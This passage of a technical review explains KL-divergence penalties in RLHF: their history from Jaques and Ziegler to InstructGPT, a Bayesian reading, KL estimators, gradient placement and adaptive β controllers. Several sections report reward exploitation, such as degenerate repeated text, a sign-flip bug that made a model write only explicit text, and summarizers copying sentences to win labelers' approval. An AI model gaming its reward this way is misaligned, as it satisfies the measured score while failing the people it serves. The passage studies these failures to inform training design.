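Multiplying by c gives the modern objective, with c as β. Earlier work on text had used the pretrained network only as a starting point, so reinforcement learning could overwrite what the network had learned. Jaques and colleagues wanted to keep that knowledge because their rules described good melodies incompletely. They also needed the rules, because the network had not learned any structure from the data.

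They also pointed out that the penalty contains two incentives:

−KL(π‖p) = E[log p] + entropy of π.

The first term rewards notes to which the frozen network assigns high probability. The entropy term rewards variety. Without it, the best policy would always choose the same note in the same situation.

Training cut the share of notes in excessively repeated runs from 63% to almost zero. With the music rules as the only reward, the network drifted until its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the frozen copy, about what random choice among the 38 available actions would produce. Listeners preferred the melodies from all three versions of the method to those of the original network. The listening test did not include the network trained on rules alone, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

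The same paper reports an early case of reward exploitation. A model trained to write the chemical formulas of drug-like molecules could score well by producing the single letter N or an endless chain of carbon atoms, so the researchers added further penalties by hand. Valid molecules then rose from 30% to 36% of the output, but a measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the model favored simple, carbon-rich molecules. The frozen network already assigned carbon a very high probability, so the KL penalty did little to discourage it.

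*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to chatbots. The new model learned from a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots, and could not try out its own responses during training. This makes overestimated rewards especially dangerous. The algorithm looks for the word with the highest estimated future reward among 20,000, and where data are scarce, the highest estimate is often just the largest overestimate. A penalty for diverging from the pretrained model keeps the search among plausible words.

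The rewards came mostly from people's reactions, such as positive sentiment, laughter and longer conversations. The model also earned reward for asking questions, regardless of how people reacted. Without the penalty, it asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote realistic sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

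Crowd workers rated each chatbot on five seven-point scales. Adding the penalty to the same algorithm raised the total rating from 11.9 to 14.0, and the best penalized version scored 14.7. The penalized chatbots drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model, but people did not rate their quality any higher. The penalty prevented most of the damage that reinforcement learning did without it, and the rewards added little that the raters valued.

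### Ziegler's penalized reward

Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty from these two papers to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For their style tasks, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books and used the result as both the starting point and the reference model, ρ. Given an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, the model generated 24 more. Labelers picked the most positive or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations of the same excerpt, and 5,000 such choices were enough to train a reward model. The researchers rescaled its scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's output, so a β of 0.1 subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation of reward per nat.

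PPO then maximized

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the reference KL. The penalty on reference KL is part of the reward, whereas PPO's adaptive penalty was a separate term in the objective and applied to step KL.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task's definition, because they asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

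One of their comparisons bears on whether the reward model stayed valid as the policy changed. They trained some reward models only on the reference model's text and kept updating others with labels on the policy's latest output. If the policy had moved beyond the range of the first kind, training with the updated models should have produced better continuations. Labelers had no clear preference on either style task, with splits of 50–50 and 48–52. So at KL targets of 6 and 10 nats, a reward model that had seen only the reference model's text was good enough for these simple tasks. Labelers preferred continuations from policies trained this way to the reference model's own 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness.

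### A controller for reference KL

The reason for adapting β was practical. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed the divergence and let β vary:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

The error e is the gap between measured and target KL as a fraction of the target, clipped to ±20%. Multiplying e by the gain of 0.1 limits each change in β to 2%. At this maximum rate, doubling β takes 35 updates, since 1.02³⁵ ≈ 2, and halving it takes about as many. Because each update changes β by a small percentage, β can approach zero but never become negative, so the penalty cannot become a reward for divergence.

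The trace below uses a target of 10 nats and a starting β of 0.1. The KL values are invented, and β follows from the formula.

| Updates | Measured KL (nats) | Error after clipping | β at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | Rises from 0 to 8 | −0.2 | 0.036 |
| 51–60 | About 9 | −0.1 | 0.033 |
| 61–95 | 12 or more | +0.2 | 0.066 |
| 96–105 | About 11 | +0.1 | 0.073 |
| 106 onward | 10 | 0 | 0.073 |

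The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the measured KL is zero and the controller immediately weakens the penalty. By the time the KL nears 10 nats, β has fallen by two-thirds, and the policy overshoots. Ziegler and colleagues called their rule a proportional controller in log space, because each change in log β is roughly proportional to the error. But this makes log β a running sum of past errors, so in the terms of Stooke and colleagues the rule is integral control, which tends to overshoot. A style run was long enough for the controller to correct the overshoot, since two million episodes in batches of 1,024 make about 1,950 batches, and β could double many times even with only one adjustment per batch.

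If the KL is 30 nats and the target is 10, PPO's rule for step KL doubles β at once, while Ziegler's rule raises it by 2%. If the KL is 12, PPO's rule leaves β unchanged, because 12 is inside its band of 6.7 to 15, while Ziegler's still raises it by the same 2%, its maximum. The slower rule suits reference KL. Step KL restarts at every update, so the next measurement shows the full effect of a new β. Reference KL builds up over many updates and needs many more to come back down, so a rule that doubled β at every measurement could raise it far too high before the KL had fallen much.

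Ziegler and colleagues used the targets of 6 and 10 nats for the full-size model. They used a target of 8 nats for a mock task on a 124-million-parameter model, where the reward came from a classifier trained on product reviews rather than from people. For summarization, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts instead of using the controller.

They used the mock task to plot reward against KL. Because the reward was known exactly, they could estimate the best possible reward at each divergence by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). Trained policies approached this optimum only with longer training. At larger divergences the estimate required too many samples, because the high-reward continuations it depends on are too rare in the reference model's output. The trained policies' reward kept rising there, but their samples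 became less natural. Such a curve shows how much reward each extra nat of KL adds, but not how much divergence to allow, because the reward doesn't measure naturalness.

### What the penalty prevented, and what it preserved

Without any penalty, the mock-sentiment model reached a score of about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability under the classifier that the text is positive. In the printed samples, it continued three unrelated story excerpts with the same words: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues then tried an entropy bonus alone, with a target of 30 nats. The score was about the same and the text was more varied, but it was still gibberish. Of the two terms that Jaques and colleagues had described, the entropy term was therefore not enough, and the coherence came from the term that favors text with a high probability under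 the reference model.

A programming mistake showed the limits of that protection. While reorganizing their code, the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training rewarded negative sentiment while still keeping the text close to natural language. (Presumably one flip reversed the whole objective, including the penalty, and the other restored the penalty.) The instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only such text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

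In this run, the penalty kept the text fluent, as intended, but that made the result worse because fluent explicit text is more harmful than gibberish. GPT-2 could already write such text, so a moderate divergence was enough to make it the only output.

The summarization models learned a milder shortcut, which was to copy sentences from the source. GPT-2, the reference model, already did this sometimes, and copied sentences were usually accurate. After training with 60,000 labels, the policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking mainly for copying because it was quick. As with the carbon-rich molecules, a KL penalty is weak against an exploit that is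 already likely under the reference model.

### The return to fixed coefficients

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and closer supervision of labelers. They fixed β at 0.05 for both main runs and varied it only in a separate experiment on overoptimization. They did not argue for a fixed value over a controller. One likely reason for the choice is that the controller was meant to make runs comparable at equal divergence, which matters less when the final model is chosen by human evaluation.

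The reference model also changed, to one already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, so the penalty pulled the policy toward competent summaries instead of general text. Labelers judged the whole summary, and coherence no longer depended on the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues kept only two of Ziegler's three reasons for the penalty: it acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy where the reward model is valid. The two papers' penalty coefficients are not comparable, even though both used Reddit posts for training, because the rewards were on different scales. Ziegler and colleagues scaled rewards to a variance of 1, while Stiennon and colleagues left them as log-odds of being preferred and only shifted them so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

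InstructGPT kept a fixed coefficient and a fine-tuned reference model. The penalty was meant to limit overoptimization, but it did not protect all of the model's earlier skills. The model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates that raised the probability of pretraining text, without reducing labelers' preference for the responses. The penalty measured divergence only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which were mostly customers' instructions, so the policy could lose skill on other kinds of text with little increase in the penalty.

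Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant also used a fixed coefficient. It is better known in this literature for finding that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the reference KL throughout training, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence.

### The Bayesian reading

By 2022 the penalty was standard, but according to Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, few people understood the motivation for it. They argue that the penalty would be needed even with a perfect reward, although it is usually explained as protection against a faulty one. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among those that tie. They call this distribution collapse, and neither better exploration nor a better reward prevents it. To the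 possible objection that only the best output matters in a task such as translation, they reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most likely output is often poor.

In their account, the reference model is a prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward. Updating the prior on this evidence gives the posterior, which is the tilted reference. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the prior odds of B are 1 to 9. With β = 0.2, the evidence favors B by a factor of 148, so the posterior odds are about 16 to 1. A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence. Maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the divergence from this posterior, so reinforcement learning becomes a form of variational inference, a standard way of approximating posteriors that are hard to compute.

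This separates choosing a target distribution from choosing how to approximate it, two decisions that RLHF usually merges. For example, sampling from the reference model and discarding unacceptable responses approximates a posterior without any training. Either decision can also go wrong on its own. Ziegler's sign error defined the wrong posterior, whereas the shortfall after two million episodes came from approximating the right one poorly.

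Korbak and colleagues question whether reinforcement learning is a suitable framework. They argue that reward maximization degenerates without the divergence term. Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes divergence, not because it maximizes reward. The comparison supports keeping the divergence term, but the reward still determines the posterior, so a bad reward does as much harm under either description.

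They acknowledge that their account does not yet explain Anthropic's square-root relationship. A simple case partly explains it. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Weighting each response by exp(r/β) moves the curve up by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged, at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain in reward is then σ·√(2·KL), proportional to the square root of the divergence. If σ is 1, a policy at 10 nats gains about 4.5 standard deviations, and the matching β is 0.22. Halving β quadruples the divergence, not far from the fivefold increase among the summarization policies of Stiennon and colleagues. However, this calculation compares fully trained policies with different values of β, whereas Anthropic measured policies during training.

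Korbak and colleagues also concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on how to set parameters such as β. An adaptive controller makes this gap more obvious because every change in β defines a new posterior. In the trace above, β falls from 0.1 to 0.033. For a response that scores one point higher than another, this raises the evidence in its favor from a factor of 22,000 to more than ten trillion. The controller sets the strength of the evidence based on how far the policy has moved from the prior, without any new information about the reward.

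## How is divergence measured during training, and in what units?

An adaptive controller can move β in the wrong direction if its estimate of the divergence is inaccurate. If the true divergence is 12 nats but the estimate is 8, a controller with a target of 10 lowers β when it should raise it. Many robot policies avoid this problem because they draw their actions from Gaussian distributions, whose KL divergence has an exact formula. Language models have no such formula. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the definition sums over every possible text. Even the 24-token continuations that Ziegler and colleagues used are too numerous to sum over, since GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10¹¹³ of them.

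Developers estimate the divergence from batches of responses that the policy already generates for training. The policy and the reference model each assign a probability to every token in those responses. The divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions at each token, so developers can compute the estimate token by token.

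### Three estimators

For a sample y drawn from the policy, let r = π_ref(y)/π(y). Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many RLHF libraries follow, compared three estimators:

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½(log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is unbiased because its average over the policy's samples is, by definition, the KL divergence. But k1 is negative for any sample that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model. These negative values cancel most of the positive ones, which makes the average noisy.

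The k2 estimator squares the logarithm, which removes the negative values. Its average is a different measure of divergence, but it matches KL to second order when the two distributions are close, so the bias is small in that case.

k3 starts from k1 and adds r − 1. The average of r is Σ π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1, so the added term averages zero and leaves k3 unbiased. It also tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels much of the noise. And because log r never exceeds r − 1, k3 is never negative.

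Suppose training raises one token's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers the others proportionally, from a total of 0.8 to 0.7. If the policy samples that token, r is 0.2/0.3, or 0.667. If it samples any other token, r is 0.8/0.7, or 1.143. The true divergence is 0.0282 nats.

| Estimator | Value for the token that rose | Value for any other token | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
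| k1 | 0.405 | −0.134 | 0.0282 | 0.247 |
| k2 | 0.082 | 0.009 | 0.0309 | 0.034 |
| k3 | 0.072 | 0.009 | 0.0282 | 0.029 |

k1 would need about 7,700 such tokens to bring its standard error down to a tenth of the true value, and k3 would need about 100. The bias of k2 is 10% here. In Schulman's test with two bell curves, k2's bias was 0.2% at a divergence of 0.005 nats and 25% at 0.5 nats. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than the other two.

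Amini and colleagues point out that k3 is not guaranteed to have lower variance than k1, and that its variance can be unbounded. The problem arises when the policy has almost stopped giving a response that the reference model still gives often. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, while the policy answers "no" once in 1,000 times. The true divergence is 0.69 nats. k3 is 0.19 for a "yes" and 493 for a "no", so its average depends heavily on how many "no" answers are sampled. More than a third of batches of 1,000 answers contain none, and in those k3 averages 0.19 nats. k1 is 0.69 for every "yes", so its estimate stays accurate in those batches. A controller that relied on k3 would get far too low an estimate from those batches and weaken the penalty, then get far too high an estimate when a batch contained several "no" answers.

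*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes how the AlpacaFarm implementation of RLHF replaces negative values of k1 with zero. This lowers the variance but adds bias. Doing this for each token in the table above would give an average of 0.122 nats, more than four times the true value.

A better remedy is to calculate the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, instead of looking only at the token drawn. Both models already compute the probabilities this requires, which cover the whole vocabulary. In the table's example, this gives 0.0282 every time. Chance still affects which preceding text the policy has written, but Amini and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and never has a higher variance than k1. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with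 Disfluent Judges*, used this method to train a Norwegian model and found the extra computation negligible. It needs more memory, because the software must keep a full set of probabilities for each token instead of one number.

### Inside the reward or in the loss

The penalty can be applied to the reward or to the loss, the quantity that training software reduces by following its gradient. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β·k1 from the reward. The algorithm then treats the penalized reward as a fixed number and makes responses with higher penalized rewards more probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, compares each response with others to the same prompt and adds β·k3 to the loss instead.

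The policy responds to the penalty's gradient, and an estimator with the right average value can have the wrong average gradient. A change in the model's weights alters the KL divergence in two ways: it changes the probability ratio for each response, and it changes how often the policy produces that response. For an unbiased estimator k, the full gradient is

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(y)].

Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so including the divergence estimate k in the loss gives only the gradient term E[∇k]. Using k as a penalty in the reward gives only E[k · ∇log π(y)].

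When k1 is in the loss, its gradient is ∇log π(y), which doesn't depend on the reference model and averages zero because probabilities sum to one. When k1 is in the reward, it supplies the whole gradient of the divergence, because the term this leaves out averages zero. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k2 in the loss has the same average gradient as k1 in the reward, because differentiating ½(log r)² gives −log r · ∇log π(y). The gradient of k2 is therefore unbiased, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence.

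The table below applies this to the token that rose from 0.2 to 0.3. The slope is how fast the penalty grows as the token's probability rises, and its correct value is 0.539. The last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators*, for which Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

| Estimator and placement | Average slope | Training runs |
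|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.539 | Stable |
| k2 in the loss | 0.539 | Not tested |
| k3 in the loss | 0.476 | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | 0.063 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several values of β |

The formula for k3 plausibly explains the collapse when k3 is in the reward. k3 is positive whether a token has become more or less likely than under the reference model. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, the policy therefore receives a penalty for producing it and learns to produce it even less, which moves the policy further from the reference model.

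GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which pulls the policy toward the reference model but follows the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref). The pull on each response is proportional to 1 − r, but the correct factor is −log r. The two are nearly equal when r is close to 1. If the policy gives a response a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the correct factor is 6.8, but k3's is just under 1, its upper limit. This case matters most for reward exploitation, where the policy settles on text that the reference model would rarely write. For the nearly abandoned "no" in the earlier example, k3's factor is −499 instead of −6.2, so a single sample can dominate an update.

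Whether this matters in practice depends on how far the policy moves. At β = 0.05, Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for one model, and by 16% and 4% for the other. The comparisons match β rather than divergence, so some of the gain may come from a difference in the penalty's effective strength. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* found little difference between the two directions at low KL. It also reports training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the divergence starts high. In that experiment, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

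A penalty in the loss usually treats each token separately and ignores how each token affects the divergence of later ones. In that experiment, including this effect reduced the divergence faster. But applying k3 to whole responses can produce very large values, because a response that is 10 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference model has an r of about 22,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) adopted k2 for this reason.

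An adaptive controller can't correct a faulty gradient. With k1 in the loss, the penalty doesn't restrain the policy, so divergence may well exceed the target. The controller would then keep raising β, doubling it every 35 updates under Ziegler's rule, and each increase would only add noise. With k3 in the loss, a higher β can offset a pull that is too weak on average, but it also strengthens the excessive pull on responses the policy has abandoned.

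### Corrections for older samples

The calculations so far assume that the current policy generated the responses. But training makes several updates on each batch, so most updates use text from a slightly older policy, π_old. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* shows that GRPO's penalty leaves out the weight π/π_old needed to correct for this.

DeepSeek added the weight in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), multiplying k3 by π/π_old for each token. This corrects the gradient even when the two policies are identical. The weight then equals 1, but its gradient is ∇log π, so differentiating the product gives

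(k3 + 1 − r) · ∇log π = −log r · ∇log π,

which is the correct gradient for that token. In the table, it amounts to adding the slopes of k3 in the reward and k3 in the loss: 0.063 + 0.476 = 0.539. DeepSeek reported that the uncorrected version gave huge weights to tokens much less likely under the policy than under the reference model, and that the resulting noise built up and degraded the model's output. The correction works token by token. Weighting whole responses would also account for later tokens, but Shah and colleagues note that such weights vary too much for long texts.

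*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another fix, an estimator called k3+ that has the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. Developers can choose the value and gradient separately because a controller needs only an accurate value and the optimizer needs only an accurate gradient.

### Why published budgets are hard to compare

Even a perfect estimate of KL divergence can be reported per response or per token. Ziegler's target of 10 nats for positive sentiment was a total for each 24-token continuation, or 0.42 nats per token. At that rate, a token in the policy's text is on geometric average 1.5 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. A 2,000-token response at the same rate would total 833 nats. If a developer instead kept the total at 10 nats, the longer response would have only 0.005 nats per token, 83 times less than the short continuation, and the average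 probability ratio would be 1.005.

Neither nats per response nor nats per token suits every kind of change. If a policy alters its word choice throughout, the total grows with length and the per-token figure stays about the same. If it changes only its opening decision, such as whether to refuse a request, the total stays about the same and the per-token figure shrinks as the response gets longer. For example, a divergence of 10 nats confined to the first 20 tokens averages 0.005 nats per token over a 2,000-token response. Under a per-response target, a policy that learns to write longer answers can trigger a stronger penalty without changing its style.

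Per-token averages also depend on how the average is taken. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a total divergence of 2 nats, and another has 900 tokens and 9 nats. GRPO averages within each response and then across responses, which gives 0.015 nats per token. *KDRL* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a stronger model, averages over all the tokens together, which gives 0.011 nats per token. The average per response is 5.5 nats. In GRPO, dividing by length does not weaken the penalty relative to the reward, because the algorithm divides the reward term by the same length.

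Sampling temperature can change the measured divergence before training starts. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. Ziegler and colleagues built a temperature of 0.7 into the reference model for the style tasks, so the policy and the reference started at zero divergence. If they had compared the policy with the unmodified model, the starting divergence would have been above zero. For a choice between two tokens at 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.7 raises the first to about 88%, a divergence of 0.022 nats. Over 2,000 such choices, that adds up to 44 nats.

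Sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens cause a related problem, because k3 is an unbiased estimate only if the tokens come from the distribution whose probabilities enter the formula, according to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. To address this, DeepSeek records which tokens the sampler discarded and excludes the same ones when it computes the policy's probabilities in training. Even with identical settings, the system that generates text can also assign slightly different probabilities from the system that trains on it.

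Two KL budgets are also comparable only if they measure divergence in the same direction. With k3 in the loss, the logged value estimates KL(π‖π_ref), but the gradient reduces the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π).

Every published figure is an average over some set of prompts. Ziegler's came from excerpts of books, and the same policy could diverge by a quite different amount on questions about medicine or code. An average can also hide extreme cases. A policy that diverges by 5 nats on 99% of prompts and 500 nats on the remaining 1% averages 9.95 nats, so a controller with a target of 10 would leave β almost unchanged.

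## What does holding divergence at a target achieve that a fixed coefficient does not?

A KL target can make the divergence predictable when the reward scale, random seed or model size would otherwise change it. In theory, it can't raise the maximum reward a policy can earn at a given divergence, because a fixed coefficient β and a KL target lead to the same family of policies.

### The Gaussian case

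Suppose again that the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, now with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Under the tilted reference, the density of the rewards is proportional to

exp( −(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + r/β ).

Completing the square turns the exponent into −(r − μ − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. This is a bell curve of the same width whose mean is higher by σ²/β. The divergence is the average of r/β − log Z under the new curve. The average of r is now μ + σ²/β, and log Z is μ/β + σ²/(2β²), so

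KL = σ²/(2β²), and the gain in reward = σ²/β = σ·√(2·KL).

The divergence depends only on the ratio of σ to β. With σ = 1 and β = 0.25, the policy gains 4 points of reward at a divergence of 8 nats. Doubling every reward raises σ to 2, and the same β then leads to a divergence of 32 nats. A controller with a target of 8 nats would raise β to 0.5, which restores the ratio and gives the same policy as the original rewards.

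| σ | KL at β = 0.25 | Gain at β = 0.25 | β for a target of 8 nats | Gain at 8 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 nats | 1 standard deviation | 0.0625 | 4 standard deviations |
| 1 | 8 nats | 4 standard deviations | 0.25 | 4 standard deviations |
| 2 | 32 nats | 8 standard deviations | 0.5 | 4 standard deviations |

In this example, a developer could get the same protection without a controller by dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, since a β of 0.25 would then always give a divergence of 8 nats. But real rewards are not exactly Gaussian, and real training often stops short of the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards, but runs with the same β still ended at different divergences.

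In the same example, a single β divides the average divergence unevenly among prompts. If σ is 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half, a controller with an average target of 8 nats settles at a β of about 0.28. This puts the policy 1.6 nats from the reference on the first group and 14.4 nats on the second, for an average gain of 4.5 points. Holding every prompt at 8 nats would give gains of 2 and 6, for an average of 4. A single β does better because it makes the marginal reward per nat the same on every prompt. A method that gives each example its own coefficient therefore needs a justification other than higher average gain, such as evidence that some rewards are less trustworthy than others.

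### Making runs comparable

For a given β and reward model, the best policy doesn't depend on the random seed. The variation in divergence that led Ziegler and colleagues to use a controller must therefore have come from incomplete training or from differences in the reward models. Either way, reward tends to rise with divergence, so a run can look better simply because it moved further from the original model. Comparing runs at equal divergence rules this out.

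Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, used a target in this way. Pixelis is an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos by calling tools such as zoom and object tracking. One term in its reward encourages consecutive steps to be related. Zhou tried three alternatives to this term, adjusting the weight on each so that every version trained at a KL of about 0.15 per token. The alternatives lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points, and a difference in divergence can't explain the drop.

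The same β also produces different divergences in models of different sizes. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studied honesty training in five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. An earlier study had kept β at 0.1. To account for model size, Hollinsworth and colleagues let a controller adjust β to hold reference KL at 0.15, which was within the range the earlier study had observed. They report that the measured KL stayed close to the target.

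The coefficient varied considerably during training. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its median was between 0.09 and 0.20 in five runs under different training conditions. In one of these runs, it ranged from 0.05, the lowest value the controller allowed, to 7.76. The median in that run was only 0.13, so the high values were probably brief.

As a check, Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the main Llama runs with a fixed β. Divergence now varied across model sizes and was higher in the conditions where the reward favored a larger change in behavior, but the results on the main honesty measure were very close to those from the controlled runs. So although the controller had equalized divergence as intended, the study's main finding did not depend on it. Either the measure was insensitive to divergence in this range, or other effects of model size happened to offset the differences.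 The check can't tell which explanation is right, because divergence and model size changed together.

The same study offers some evidence that a target reduces the need for tuning, since it lists one set of controller settings for models whose sizes differ by a factor of several hundred. However, a single fixed β also led to the same conclusion, and the controller has seven settings of its own. For step KL, PPO's adaptive rule barely improved on the best fixed coefficient. The clearest benefit of a target is therefore that it lets runs be compared at the same divergence, and there is much weaker evidence that it also produces better models.

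### PID control of reference KL

The controller of Hollinsworth and colleagues follows the three-term design that Stooke and colleagues proposed for safety costs. With the published settings, it has the form

β = 5 · (KL − 0.15) + 0.01 · (sum of past gaps) + 50 · (smoothed rise in KL),

with a floor of 0.05. If KL reaches 0.20, the proportional term immediately adds 0.25 to β. The integral term grows by only 0.0005 per update at that gap, so it would need 260 updates to supply the median β of 0.13 by itself. A whole run had only about 430 updates. The proportional term must therefore have done much of the work, and it can supply a β of 0.13 only while KL is 0.026 above the target. The formula thus predicts that KL will settle slightly too high. It also suggests what the peak of 7.76 means, since β could hardly get that high unless the measured KL briefly reached about ten times the target.

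Noise is a particular problem for the derivative term, because KL estimates from single batches fluctuate even when the policy is barely changing. Hollinsworth and colleagues smooth the change in KL with a moving average and only then discard falls. Suppose the estimates alternate between 0.14 and 0.16. If the controller discarded falls first, the average rise would be 0.01 per update, and multiplying by 50 would add 0.5 to β although KL had no trend. Smoothing first makes the rises and falls cancel.

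But smoothing makes the derivative term slow to respond to a real rise, because with a decay of 0.99 the moving average reflects roughly the last 100 updates, nearly a quarter of the run. The sampled responses are also one update out of date, because the training system saves time by generating each batch with the previous policy. Reference KL is also slow to fall once β rises. Developers tend to face a tradeoff between reducing the noise and shortening the delay.

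A third difficulty is integral windup, in which a controller keeps accumulating errors that it can't correct. Suppose a run under Ziegler's controller stays at least 20% below its target for 500 updates, perhaps because there is little reward left to gain. β shrinks by 2% with each update and ends at 0.004% of its starting value. If the policy then finds an exploit and diverges rapidly, β takes about 510 updates at the maximum rate to recover, and for most of that time there is almost no penalty.

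Zhou's controller limits windup explicitly. Its rule is

new β = β · [1 + 0.30·e + 0.05·(sum of past e) + 0.10·(change in e)],

where e is the gap between measured and target KL as a fraction of the target. The sum can't go beyond ±5, and β must stay between 0.001 and 100. These limits matter more than in the additive formula, because the rule multiplies β. Under multiplication, even the 0.30·e term accumulates from one update to the next, as in Ziegler's controller, and the sum of past errors accumulates twice.

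The limits do not keep the penalty strong at the start of training. If KL stayed near zero, Zhou's settings would reduce β from 0.1 to the floor of 0.001 in seven updates. Zhou chose the settings to keep overshoot below 10%, so later corrections must be fast enough to compensate for this early drop. They can be that fast, because at a KL of 0.20 the 0.30·e term alone raises β by 10% per update, five times the maximum under Ziegler's rule. Zhou found the same settings adequate for two stages of training but advises retuning them for models of other sizes.

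### A target makes a run use its whole allowance

A target protects against changes in the reward scale because the controller measures only divergence, but this also causes the target's greatest drawback. The controller reacts the same way whether rewards are small because someone changed the units or because the responses hardly differ in quality.

In the first row of the table, where σ is 0.25, a fixed β of 0.25 moves the policy only 0.5 nats because few differences in reward are large enough to justify the penalty. A target of 8 nats lowers β to 0.0625, and training then selects for the same small differences until the policy's average reward is 4 standard deviations above the reference model's. A weak signal that would have little influence under a fixed coefficient therefore has as much influence as a strong one under a target. If most of the variation in reward is noise or a quirk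 of the reward model, a policy held at the target learns mainly that.

A divergence budget, or ceiling, avoids this only if something else restrains the policy below it. In the Gaussian case reward always rises with divergence, so the best policy subject to KL ≤ 8 lies at exactly 8 nats. The developer must therefore keep an ordinary penalty as well. One simple rule is

β in use = the larger of β₀ and the controller's β,

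where β₀ is the lowest coefficient the developer would accept. With β₀ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the policy settles at 2 nats and the ceiling of 8 has no effect. If σ rises to 3, β₀ alone would allow 18 nats, so the controller raises β to 0.75 and holds the policy at 8. With a target of 8 nats, both runs would end at 8.

The formal objective doesn't show whether a system treats its KL value as a ceiling or a target. Hollinsworth and colleagues write theirs as maximizing reward subject to a limit on KL, which suggests a ceiling. But their controller lowers β toward 0.05 whenever KL is below 0.15, and measured KL stayed close to 0.15, so in practice the limit was a target. This suited their purpose because a ceiling would have let the models stop at different divergences, making them harder to compare. The same behavior is a disadvantage for a developer who wants to limit drift in a model that people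 will use, because the controller weakens the penalty when KL is below the target even if the extra divergence isn't worthwhile.

### Corridors and moving references

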